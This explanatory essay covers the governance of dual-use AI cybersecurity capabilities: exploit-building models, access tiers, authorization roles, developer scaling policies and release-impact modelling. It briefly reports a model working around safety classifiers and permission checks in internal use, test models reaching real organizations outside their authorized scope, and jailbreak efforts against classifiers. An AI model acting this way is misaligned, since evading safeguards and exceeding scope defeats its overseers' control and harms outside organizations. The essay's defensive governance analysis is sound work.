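# Governing high-impact dual-use AI security capabilities from development to retirement

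## Dual-use security capabilities and their lifecycle

A dual-use security capability is an AI system's ability to do computer-security work that serves both defence and attack. Finding software flaws is the clearest example, since whoever finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Governing such a capability means establishing who is responsible for it, what it can do, who may use it and when it must be switched off. These questions must be settled again when the capability or its surroundings change.

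A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a computer do what its owner has not allowed. It is called a zero-day vulnerability while the software's developers do not know about it. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability, for example to take control of the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake, but it protects only machines whose operators install it. An autonomous agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs programs, checks the results and picks its next step without waiting for a person to approve each one.

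### One flaw, two uses

For 17 years, the file-sharing code in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers and other computers, copied part of an incoming network message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. A sender could use the overflow to run commands on the server. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model from the AI company Anthropic found the mistake and wrote a complete exploit for it, with no human help after the opening request. The team wanted exploits for defensive purposes, so that it could tell which flaws were severe and report those first. The exploit changed the assessment of this flaw, because a reading of the code had suggested that a standard protection would block the attack, and only the attempt showed that the protection did not cover this part of the code.

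FreeBSD (2026) published the flaw and its repair on 26 March and credited a researcher "using Claude". The repair, made by the developer markj (2026) in *rpcsec_gss*, added a single check that the copied data would fit. Attackers can also read the repair and use it to find the flaw on any server whose operator has not yet updated. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" for this reason. The exploit that showed defenders how severe the flaw was would also work, without changes, against an unpatched server.

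The published accounts differ on who could have carried out the kernel attack. FreeBSD limits it to authenticated users in its statement of impact, but says in its description of the problem that the client need not authenticate first. markj agrees with the description, as do Carlini and colleagues. The difference determines whether a server is at risk only from its own users or from anyone who can reach it.

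An AI provider often cannot tell whether a request for security work comes from a defender or an attacker. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about memory overflows, which could come from a researcher or from a skilled attacker in the middle of a campaign. Attackers can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Any policy will therefore turn away some defenders and help some attackers, and the provider has to decide how much of each error to accept.

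This problem became urgent in April 2026. Until then, the gap between finding a bug and building a working exploit had always slowed attackers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* recounts. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with evidence that the gap had narrowed. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. These were Anthropic's own measurements, and outsiders could check few of the wider findings because over 99% of the flaws involved were still unpatched and the company withheld the details. Anthropic released the model only to selected defenders, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives exploit-building as a main reason. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically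 to build exploits; according to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a company that declines to build a hacking tool may still produce one by building a good enough programming assistant.

### Ability, model, system and access

A developer or a government can separately govern four things that the phrase "a dangerous model" conflates. An ability is something the AI can do, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit. A model is the trained file of numbers, called weights, that carries this ability and many others. A system is the model plus the tools, instructions, and safeguards around it, such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for misuse. A grant of access lets a particular person or organization use a particular system.

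In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that detected requests related to cybersecurity and routed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with those safeguards lifted. Anthropic called Mythos 5's cyber abilities the strongest of any model in the world. In the company's tests of offensive tasks, Fable 5's safeguards kept it from making any progress, at least when nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

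The September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, took this further. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, the two have identical weights, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Every customer on the enterprise plan can still use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic thus allows wider access to the model inside this product than outside it, which makes sense because a product that returns proposed patches leaves less room for an attack than free use of the model with tools. The product could still be misused, since a scan would find the same flaws for someone who had stolen the code. Anthropic evidently accepts that risk, since Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, while its classifiers block the exchanges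 that the company considers riskier.

The distinction also affects how to interpret test results. Anthropic evaluates Mythos 5.1 to learn the underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to learn what an ordinary user will encounter. A low score for Fable 5.1 on an attack task describes the system, and someone who stole the weights or got past the classifiers could still use the underlying ability.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction in general terms. They define raw capability as what a system can do regardless of its safeguards, and they treat access, release method, safeguards and adaptability (how easily others can modify the AI) as separate influences on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Adaptability is especially hard to control in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can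 download. People who download a model get it without the developer's surrounding system, can train it further, and do not depend on the developer for continued access.

A developer that keeps control of a capability can choose options between full access and none. Irregular lists five responses to a doubtful request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after verifying the user, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it without monitoring.

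### Two meanings of "high-impact"

A security capability is high-impact when its use could do serious damage well beyond the person using it. The damage may come from a malicious user or from an AI that acts outside its authorized scope, meaning the targets and actions its user or developer has permitted. Companies and governments set different thresholds for what counts as high-impact.

US federal agencies use "high-impact" in a different sense. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, applies the term to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The label applies only to particular uses of AI by the government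 itself, so a model that can break into every major web browser is not high-impact in this sense if no agency relies on its output. The Department of Labor's only high-impact entry, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, was a tool that removes personally identifiable information.

The two senses overlap in some cases. Vought's memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when law enforcement relies on it for cyber intrusions, or when agencies use it for attack or active defence that could seriously injure people. But the memorandum excludes national security systems, and its risk-management rules exempt the intelligence agencies. These exclusions probably cover much of a government's offensive hacking.

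Still, the memorandum is a useful small example of lifecycle control because it puts duties on an agency from before a high-impact use begins until it ends. Before deployment, the agency must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot inspect the inner workings of a product it has bought, it must test from outside, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs. It must also write an impact assessment that covers purpose and expected benefit, data, possible harms, costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor for harm and for changes in the AI or its context. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it.

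The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. The officer can also certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt from the minimum practices, though the agency should still apply them where practicable.

These duties bind the agencies, and a use that does not comply must stop, but this depends on officials who classify their own uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The Department of Energy had relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which freed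 them from the requirements. Homeland Security and Justice were among the departments with no public update. Energy's relabelling may well have been correct, but outsiders have little means of checking. Any regime whose duties depend on a label has this weakness, and the temptation to choose the milder label is presumably stronger for a company that can sell a product sooner by doing so.

### The lifecycle as a sequence of decisions

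Earlier lifecycle schemes are organized by type of work. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) has seven stages: data collection, model architecture, training and evaluation, deployment, application, user interaction, and monitoring. These stages help show where to put a safeguard, but they are less useful for identifying who could have refused to proceed. The single "deployment" stage also does not distinguish between release to the company's own staff, to a few vetted users, and to everyone. For security capabilities, it is more useful to describe the lifecycle as a series of decisions that each need their own evidence and that someone can refuse.

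| Decision | What is at stake | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting or continuing a training run | Results from earlier models and from snapshots of the new one; security that keeps thieves from the weights |
| Internal deployment | Use inside the company that made the model | Tests of full ability without safeguards; tests of whether the model stays within its authorized scope; working containment and logs |
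| Limited release | Use by vetted outsiders | Who the users are and what they intend; what defenders gain from a head start; whether software maintainers can handle the flaws that users will report |
| Wide release | Use by strangers | Safeguards that hold against determined attack; the marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond what available tools already make possible |
| Material change | New tools, training, safeguards or users for an existing model | Which earlier results still hold, and fresh tests where they do not |
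| Suspension | A reversible halt | A credible sign that a condition of the earlier approval has failed; before any restart, evidence that the repair works |
| Retirement | Lasting withdrawal | A risk that no available safeguard reduces enough, or a better replacement; a list of the users, products and copies involved |

A model need not pass through these stages in order. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely on the same day that it gave a small group access to Mythos 5, and it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Internal deployment needs evidence too, even though it can look harmless. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a release, because users lose only some work if a suspension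 is mistaken, whereas nobody can recall model weights once others have downloaded them.

One check before launch is not enough, because testers don't see everything the model can do and things change afterwards. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers built scaffolds, software that steers a model through a long task, which let Mythos Preview turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human intervention. A customer with sufficient access could build such a tool months after launch. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself, and Corsi and colleagues point out that it can adapt a model for attack as well as defence.

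Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, can improve without any change to the model. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a near-0% success rate at building exploits on its own. Yet an independent research company got the same model to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with people guiding it. The two results are consistent because the internal tests did not measure whether an attacker could build an exploit with the model's help.

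Safeguards also become less effective over time. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute nonetheless made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough to detect, and began keeping 30 days of traffic partly for that purpose. The decision to launch therefore depended partly on what the company expected to detect later. Repairing safeguards can also make their documentation outdated, as when Anthropic altered one of the June model's safeguards after release and had to revise the system card.

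Vought offers a workable test for when a change should reopen a decision. A modification is significant if it changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading, and a change in the context of use counts. A new tool or a new class of users can therefore reopen the decision even if the weights stay the same. Changes outside the system can also affect the decision. Irregular suggests that a reasonable policy might refuse to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws but allow them for older ones that most operators should have patched, so a request the model once refused would become acceptable after enough people had installed the update.

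## Ownership: who answers for a capability

The owner of a capability is the named person or body that answers for it and its risks at a given stage. Holding legal title to the model doesn't settle who has this duty. Naming a company isn't enough, because a particular person has to read test reports and take urgent calls at any hour. Someone must also notice when a new tool or a new class of users has made an old approval misleading, and be able to reopen that approval.

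The named owner of a capability needs the power to stop it, and enough staff, time and information to know when to use that power. A safety lead who can only advise may take the blame for a release they could not prevent, while one who can refuse a release but has no testers must rely on what the product team reports.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for that power in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI. They contend that ethics reviews without a right of refusal produce a lot of knowledge about risk but little restraint, because nobody in the chain has both the authority and the obligation to stop a use. Their toy model gives each of *n* actors an equal share of the responsibility, 1/*n*, and multiplies it by α^(*n*−1), where α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the rest. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the enforceable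 fraction of responsibility is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13%. A binding veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model defines it that way. The formula states the worry clearly but isn't evidence for it, and the paper calls for studies of real veto decisions.

### The authority to operate

US federal agencies already divide ownership explicitly. Before an agency runs a computer system, a senior official must grant the system an authority to operate, a signed decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the process and who does what in it.

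The system owner buys or builds the system, runs it, changes it and eventually disposes of it. The owner also represents the people who need the system, and decides who gets access together with whoever is responsible for the information in it. The control assessor tests the system's protective measures, which NIST calls controls, to see whether they are in place and work as intended. The assessor reports how serious the weaknesses are and can recommend repairs, but the authorizing official decides whether the system runs and is the only person in the organization who can accept the risk. A deputy may do the official's daily work but cannot make or sign the authorization decision.

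The owner first assembles a package of evidence containing a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessor's reports and a plan for fixing known deficiencies. The authorizing official consults whoever oversees risk across the agency, then weighs the danger to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. An approval comes with conditions and normally an end date. The official can set an earlier date if concerns grow, or remove the date if monitoring is good enough to support regular reviews instead. A system that needs a trial in live conditions can get a short authorization with few users and extra logging.

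If the official refuses, the system does not start, or if it is already running, all its activity stops. The official can also withdraw an earlier approval when the owner breaks the conditions attached to it, such as by letting the monitoring lapse. The burden is on the people who want the system, because they need a current signature to keep it running and nobody has to prove it is dangerous.

The process separates the roles less cleanly than this outline suggests. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports, so the person who accepts the risk often wants the benefit too. NIST puts more weight on the assessor's independence, but the authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be, within the limits of law and policy. The arrangement guarantees that one identifiable person had the evidence and signed, but not that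 this person was impartial.

DoD (2025), a guide from the US Department of Defense, applies the authorization process to AI in a way that is awkward for anyone worried about what a model can do. The infrastructure around a model (the servers, software and connections) needs an authority to operate, but the model itself does not. The model gets a lighter assessment, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's authorization package. Adding a model to an approved system typically won't require a new authorization, although the authorizing official decides and should ask for one if the risk has changed. The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions.

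This makes sense for the guide's main concern, whether somebody could tamper with the AI or use it to get into the department's networks. But it works badly for dual-use security capabilities. A department could replace a model that cannot write exploits with one that can, on the same servers with the same controls, and a hurried official might mistake the change for a routine update.

### What a developer can copy

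Most of these arrangements would work inside an AI company. A developer can name one person to seek the model's release, another to report on the model and a third to accept the risk, and can bar the third from delegating the signature. It can give every approval an end date and written conditions, and make refusal the default, so that a missing signature stops a release just as an explicit refusal does.

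The assessor's job is harder to copy. A federal assessor checks whether each control in a catalogue does what it should, but no comparable catalogue exists for deciding how much hacking ability is tolerable. An assessor of a frontier model can report that the safeguards held against certain people for a certain number of hours, which is weaker than reporting that a control works.

The developer's official would also accept risk on behalf of people outside the company. A federal official accepts risk for other organizations and the country too, but is a government employee, and the head of the agency has a legal duty to protect its systems. An executive who approves a model that can break into hospitals accepts a risk for hospitals that have no say in the executive's appointment. An order to halt would not affect weights that strangers have already downloaded.

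### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Read literally, the policy requires both to agree, so either can refuse. It has no rule for resolving a disagreement.

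The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust can elect board members, and its own members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, so this officer apparently determines whether the board gets a vote. Directors can usually restrain or replace a chief executive by other means, but this document gives them no routine veto over a release.

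The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployments under it and receives complaints that colleagues have broken it. A federal agency would probably divide these jobs. Some safeguards limit this conflict of interest. Staff can report anonymously to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and a board member is among those who receive complaints about the officer. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced an earlier version of the policy in October 2024, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, to succeed another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in the post. A founder has the standing to refuse a chief executive but presumably also has a good deal of money in the company, and the policy forbids such an interest only for external reviewers.

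The policy has a larger gap on security capabilities. None of its four capability thresholds concerns cyber ability. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. Anthropic points out that the policy is only one part of its approach and that other documents deal with other risks. Even so, the policy does not clearly require the two officials to decide whether a model's skill at breaking into computers is acceptable, which is the decision that matters most for a model such as Mythos 5.

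Outsiders learn a fair amount about approvals but much less about refusals. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why the benefits justify the risks, and disclosing where it has made redactions. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, so the company must regularly justify its existing releases again. This is the closest the policy comes to an authorization that expires. If the two officials declined to release a model, a report would have to cover it only if staff were already using it and it posed significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

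External review is mandatory only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. It gained both powers on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

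The log also shows how Anthropic handled one of its own lapses. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal. Its new policy lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The longer interval may have been the right fix, and few companies would have volunteered the information. But Anthropic could extend the deadline it had missed because nothing outside the company bound it. Between February and July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy four more times after a complete rewrite. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

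Anthropic limits its promises because of competition, arguing that if one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, the careless ones set the pace. Sahoo and colleagues also model this pressure. In their formula, an actor who chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while competitors average *r̄*, receives β(1−*r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*². The first term is the advantage of being less restrained than the others, the second is the reputational gain and the third is the loss from restraint. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), nobody gains by changing their level of restraint when everyone is at *r* = γ/(2κ+β), or 0.15. A veto solves this in the model because it imposes one level of restraint on everybody. An officer inside a single company can enforce only that company's refusal, so the competitive pressure to approve remains as strong as before.

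OpenAI separates advice from decision more openly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation and makes the final decision on deployment, so the advisory group can object to a deployment but cannot block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision, but directors have to learn of the disagreement in time. The framework provides for public disclosure of test results and the reasoning behind a deployment, but readers would learn of an overruled objection from these disclosures only if the company chose to mention it.

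Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels can become generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) adequate. The framework gives three internal councils as examples but does not specify which of them acts in a given case. It allows a committee to refuse, but an outsider cannot tell from it which committee's refusal would block a release or who could overrule that refusal. The company aims, but does not commit, to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and it assesses that risk itself.

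### Tests that reached real organizations

Someone has to be accountable for the tests as well as the release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organizations during misconfigured tests, several of which involved the contractor Irregular. When a test leaves its authorized scope, control has failed before anyone has decided whether to release the model, and the harm falls on people who had no part in the test.

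One duty in the federal process closely fits this failure. NIST makes the authorizing official primarily responsible for setting the authorization boundary, which defines everything that one approval covers. If an outside provider operates part of the system, an agreement should describe the boundary clearly, because otherwise each party may assume that the other has secured that part. DoD adds that an AI system that interacts with systems beyond its boundary must have an agreement setting out the interaction and the authority for it. One stated purpose is to keep defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an attack. If a stray test reaches another organization, that organization has presumably signed no such agreement, and its defenders would be right to treat the activity as an attack.

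By the same reasoning, a developer and a contractor should settle who does what before a test. One party must configure the test environment, and a different person should confirm that it has no route to the outside. Someone must watch the connections while the model runs and be able to stop it without asking permission. Someone must also know whom to call if the model gets out, and must call without waiting for the company to finish its own inquiry. A contractor can do any of these tasks, but under the federal approach, hiring one does not transfer the acceptance of risk. The developer that supplied the model and commissioned the test would still answer for the result.

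In the authority-to-operate process, the assessor is the check on everyone else, and the hazard lies in the system being assessed. But a test of hacking ability is itself hazardous, and it may well run with safeguards off. It should therefore have its own authorization and conditions, like the short-term approvals that NIST describes for live trials.

Anthropic's policy covers little of this. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and would decide whether an evaluation contract counts. If the company substantiates a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may notify the public. The policy does not require the company to notify an organization whose systems one of its tests has entered, though contracts, privacy law or other company rules may well require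 this.

### Resellers, customers and people who fine-tune

A model can pass through a chain of organizations, as when a cloud company sells access to it, a software firm builds that access into a product, and a hospital buys the product. The federal process handles such chains with an authorization to use, which lets an agency rely on the existing package of evidence for a service that another federal body has already authorized, instead of repeating the tests. The agency's own authorizing official must still read the package, consider how old the results are and whether the conditions of use differ, and accept responsibility for the risk of using the service. The official can also ask the provider for more controls or add some.

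However, an authorization to use needs no end date, and it depends on the provider reporting significant changes. If the provider does not report a change, the customer's authorization stays in force based on evidence that no longer describes the service. The same can happen with a commercial model when the developer discovers a way around its safeguards and tells the reseller, but the reseller does not tell its customers.

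Resellers may also do part of the owner's work without being named as owners. NIST gives the system owner a central role in deciding who has access. A cloud company that opens accounts for a model makes some of those decisions. It may be the only party that knows who the customers are, while the developer knows more about what the model can do. Unless their contract specifies who investigates a suspicious account and who may close it, each can reasonably assume that the other will act. The customer is responsible for deciding which passwords, tools and networks the model gets. Neither the reseller nor the developer can do this for the customer, and these choices define the authorized scope in practice.

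Fine-tuning affects both the evidence about a model and the division of responsibility for it. DoD tells its organizations to define the conditions for retraining before a model goes into operation, and to include the model's source, training background and test results in the authorization package. The authorizing official can then decide whether the altered model needs a new approval. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's service is in a similar position, because the developer still runs the resulting model and can withdraw it. Whoever changed the model should be responsible for the change, and the developer should be responsible for allowing it.

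This arrangement fails for open-weight models. Someone can download a model, train it further to write exploits and upload the new version under a pseudonym. The original developer did not make that version, and the website that hosts the file can delete only its own copy. A careful organization can still appoint an official who can refuse to approve the model's use, which protects the organization from its own mistakes, but an attacker who runs the model at home doesn't need anyone's approval. Nobody then both answers for the capability and has the power to stop it. The last person who had that power was whoever approved the release of the weights.

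## Impact assessment and capability thresholds

An impact assessment estimates the harm and benefit of letting people use a capability. Test results are only one input. If testers find that a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the assessor still needs to know who would attack with it, what those people can already do, how much the model would improve their chances, how often they would try and how much damage each success would do. The assessor also has to estimate what defenders would gain.

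The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a process for this called threat modelling. Assessors usually begin with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and look at past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack. They then divide the attack into steps and identify those where attackers now get stuck, because help with an easy step changes little. They also record their assumptions about the attackers, who range from novices to advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states). Some companies treat deliberate misuse separately from damage that nobody intended.

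### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attempt one serious attack. 2% of the attempts succeed without the model and 6% succeed with it, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The model raises the expected number of successful attacks from two to six, and the four extra attacks add $200 million in expected losses.

Now suppose that a rival's tool already gives all these groups a success rate of 5%. The new model, with the same capabilities as in the first calculation, raises the expected successes from five to six, so it adds only $50 million in expected losses. This marginal risk is the right figure for deciding whether to withhold the model, because withholding it would prevent only that much loss.

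The marginal figure depends on who can get the rival tool and for how long, which an assessor may struggle to establish. If only half the groups can get the tool, the new model adds $125 million in risk. If the rival later withdraws it, the figure returns to $200 million. Marginal figures can also mislead when several companies rely on them in turn. If four companies each raise the success rate by one point, taking it from 2% to 6%, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of $50 million, but together they have added $200 million without anyone approving an increase that large.

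A fixed baseline guards against this. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that was not possible with older tools, such as those of 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so Amazon's baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better tool. An assessor needs the moving baseline to see what a single company can prevent by holding back, and the fixed one to see how much danger the industry has added.

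OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions stop OpenAI from matching its most careless competitor, but they would let it lower its safeguards to just above that competitor's level.

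The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate. If the model makes attacks so cheap that each of 100 groups tries three times, 300 attempts at a 6% success rate produce 18 successes instead of the original two. The 16 additional successes add $800 million in losses. A capability test can't measure how many attempts there will be, because that depends on the attackers' costs and motives.

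Rare, very large losses can outweigh the ordinary ones. Suppose that one success in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs a further $200 billion. Against the original 2% baseline, the four extra successes add $800 million in expected catastrophic losses, four times the ordinary loss. If the chance is one in 10,000, they add $80 million. There are probably too few past cases to tell these two probabilities apart, yet the choice between them can change the assessment's conclusion. OpenAI's framework focuses on such large losses, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ordinary $200 million loss in the example is about a thousandth of that economic threshold.

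The defenders' gain should be measured against the same baseline as the attackers'. If defenders with the model prevent $120 million of losses, the model looks harmful compared with the $200 million and beneficial compared with the $50 million. The comparison with $50 million is unfair, though, because the rival tool presumably helps defenders too. If they could already prevent $100 million of losses with that tool, the new model adds $20 million of protection and $50 million of loss, so it again looks harmful.

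### Whom withholding delays

The example assumes that attackers either have the rival tool today or lack it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how long each group would need to find a substitute if a laboratory withheld its model. A substitute could be a stolen copy, a model trained on the original's answers, access bought through an intermediary or a comparable foreign release. A state agency may have several of these options and a small hospital none, in which case withholding the model delays the hospital more.

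Commey models a social planner who compares four policies for a dual-use AI model that a laboratory already has. The laboratory can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before public release, publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Three groups use the capability. Sophisticated adversaries look for substitutes and can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. Opportunistic adversaries act mainly when access is easy. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations.

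Commey assumes that the laboratory follows its announced policy, and that a group has either an adequate substitute or none. Commey also assumes that each group's rate of obtaining substitutes is constant and does not depend on what other groups obtain. Social welfare is the discounted flow of benefits minus harms, with a one-time deduction for losses that persist because nobody can recall published weights. The independence assumption is probably the weakest, since one leak posted online could supply every group on the same day.

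Proposition 2 concerns how much a release adds to each group's capability by a chosen date. Let λ be the rate at which a group obtains substitutes, so that its average wait is 1/λ years, and let *q* be the usefulness of the capability to that group. If the laboratory withholds the model, the group still lacks a substitute after *t* years with probability e^(−λ*t*). A release gives the group the capability with certainty, so the expected gain is

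Δ*C* = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Release therefore helps defenders (D) more than it helps sophisticated adversaries (S) exactly when *q*_D/*q*_S > e^(−(λ_S−λ_D)*t*). If the capability is equally useful to both, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from release. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release adds 0.39*q* to the adversaries and 0.50*q* to the defenders at one year.

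Commey gives cases where release favours adversaries, and does not conclude from this that release is better. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release gives adversaries about 3.7 times as much as it gives defenders. Releasing a capability that is five times as useful for attack as for defence can also favour adversaries, even when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full *q*. Anyone who cites the proposition in favour of release needs an estimate of how many such attackers there are and how much damage they would do.

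A head start for defenders is useful only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working. A longer head start barely helps, because the chance can never exceed 11.1% with these averages.

Commey also ranked the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access ranked first in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges of assumed values, and in 7.7% when they were narrowed.

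Better data could settle some of this, but the most important quantities have not been measured, so for now the model is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems performed comparably to closed systems released four to seven months earlier. As Commey points out, this is a gap between release dates, and a particular attacker or hospital may need much more or less time to obtain a substitute and put it to use.

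Commey proposes that companies answer these questions in a release memorandum. The memorandum should name the period under consideration and the affected groups, and give each group's probability of access with and without the release. It should also cite evidence of how effectively each group turns access into attack or protection. It should list the events that would reopen the decision, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protection.

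### The developers' thresholds

A company that releases several models a year can hardly produce such an estimate from scratch for each one, so developers set thresholds in advance. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the likelihood or severity of harm, and the model's contribution to a specific threat scenario. Computing power is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. Thresholds based on harm address what matters, but applying them requires uncertain estimates like those in the invented example. Most companies base their thresholds on abilities. Their cyber thresholds typically cover models that significantly help people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and models that can conduct whole attacks by themselves.

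The table gives OpenAI's wording from its framework, and Google's and Anthropic's as the Forum lists them.

| Threshold | Wording | What the company must do when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so "by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or else "by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Protect the model to OpenAI's High security standard; have safeguards against misuse before outside deployment, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment; contribute to better cyberdefence |
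| OpenAI, Critical | When it has tools to work with, the model "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Alternatively, it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from "only a high level desired goal" | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard; keep the risk sufficiently low during development as well as after release |
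| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", where sufficient means enough "for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Under the February 2025 policy, have a governance body find the safety case adequate before general availability |
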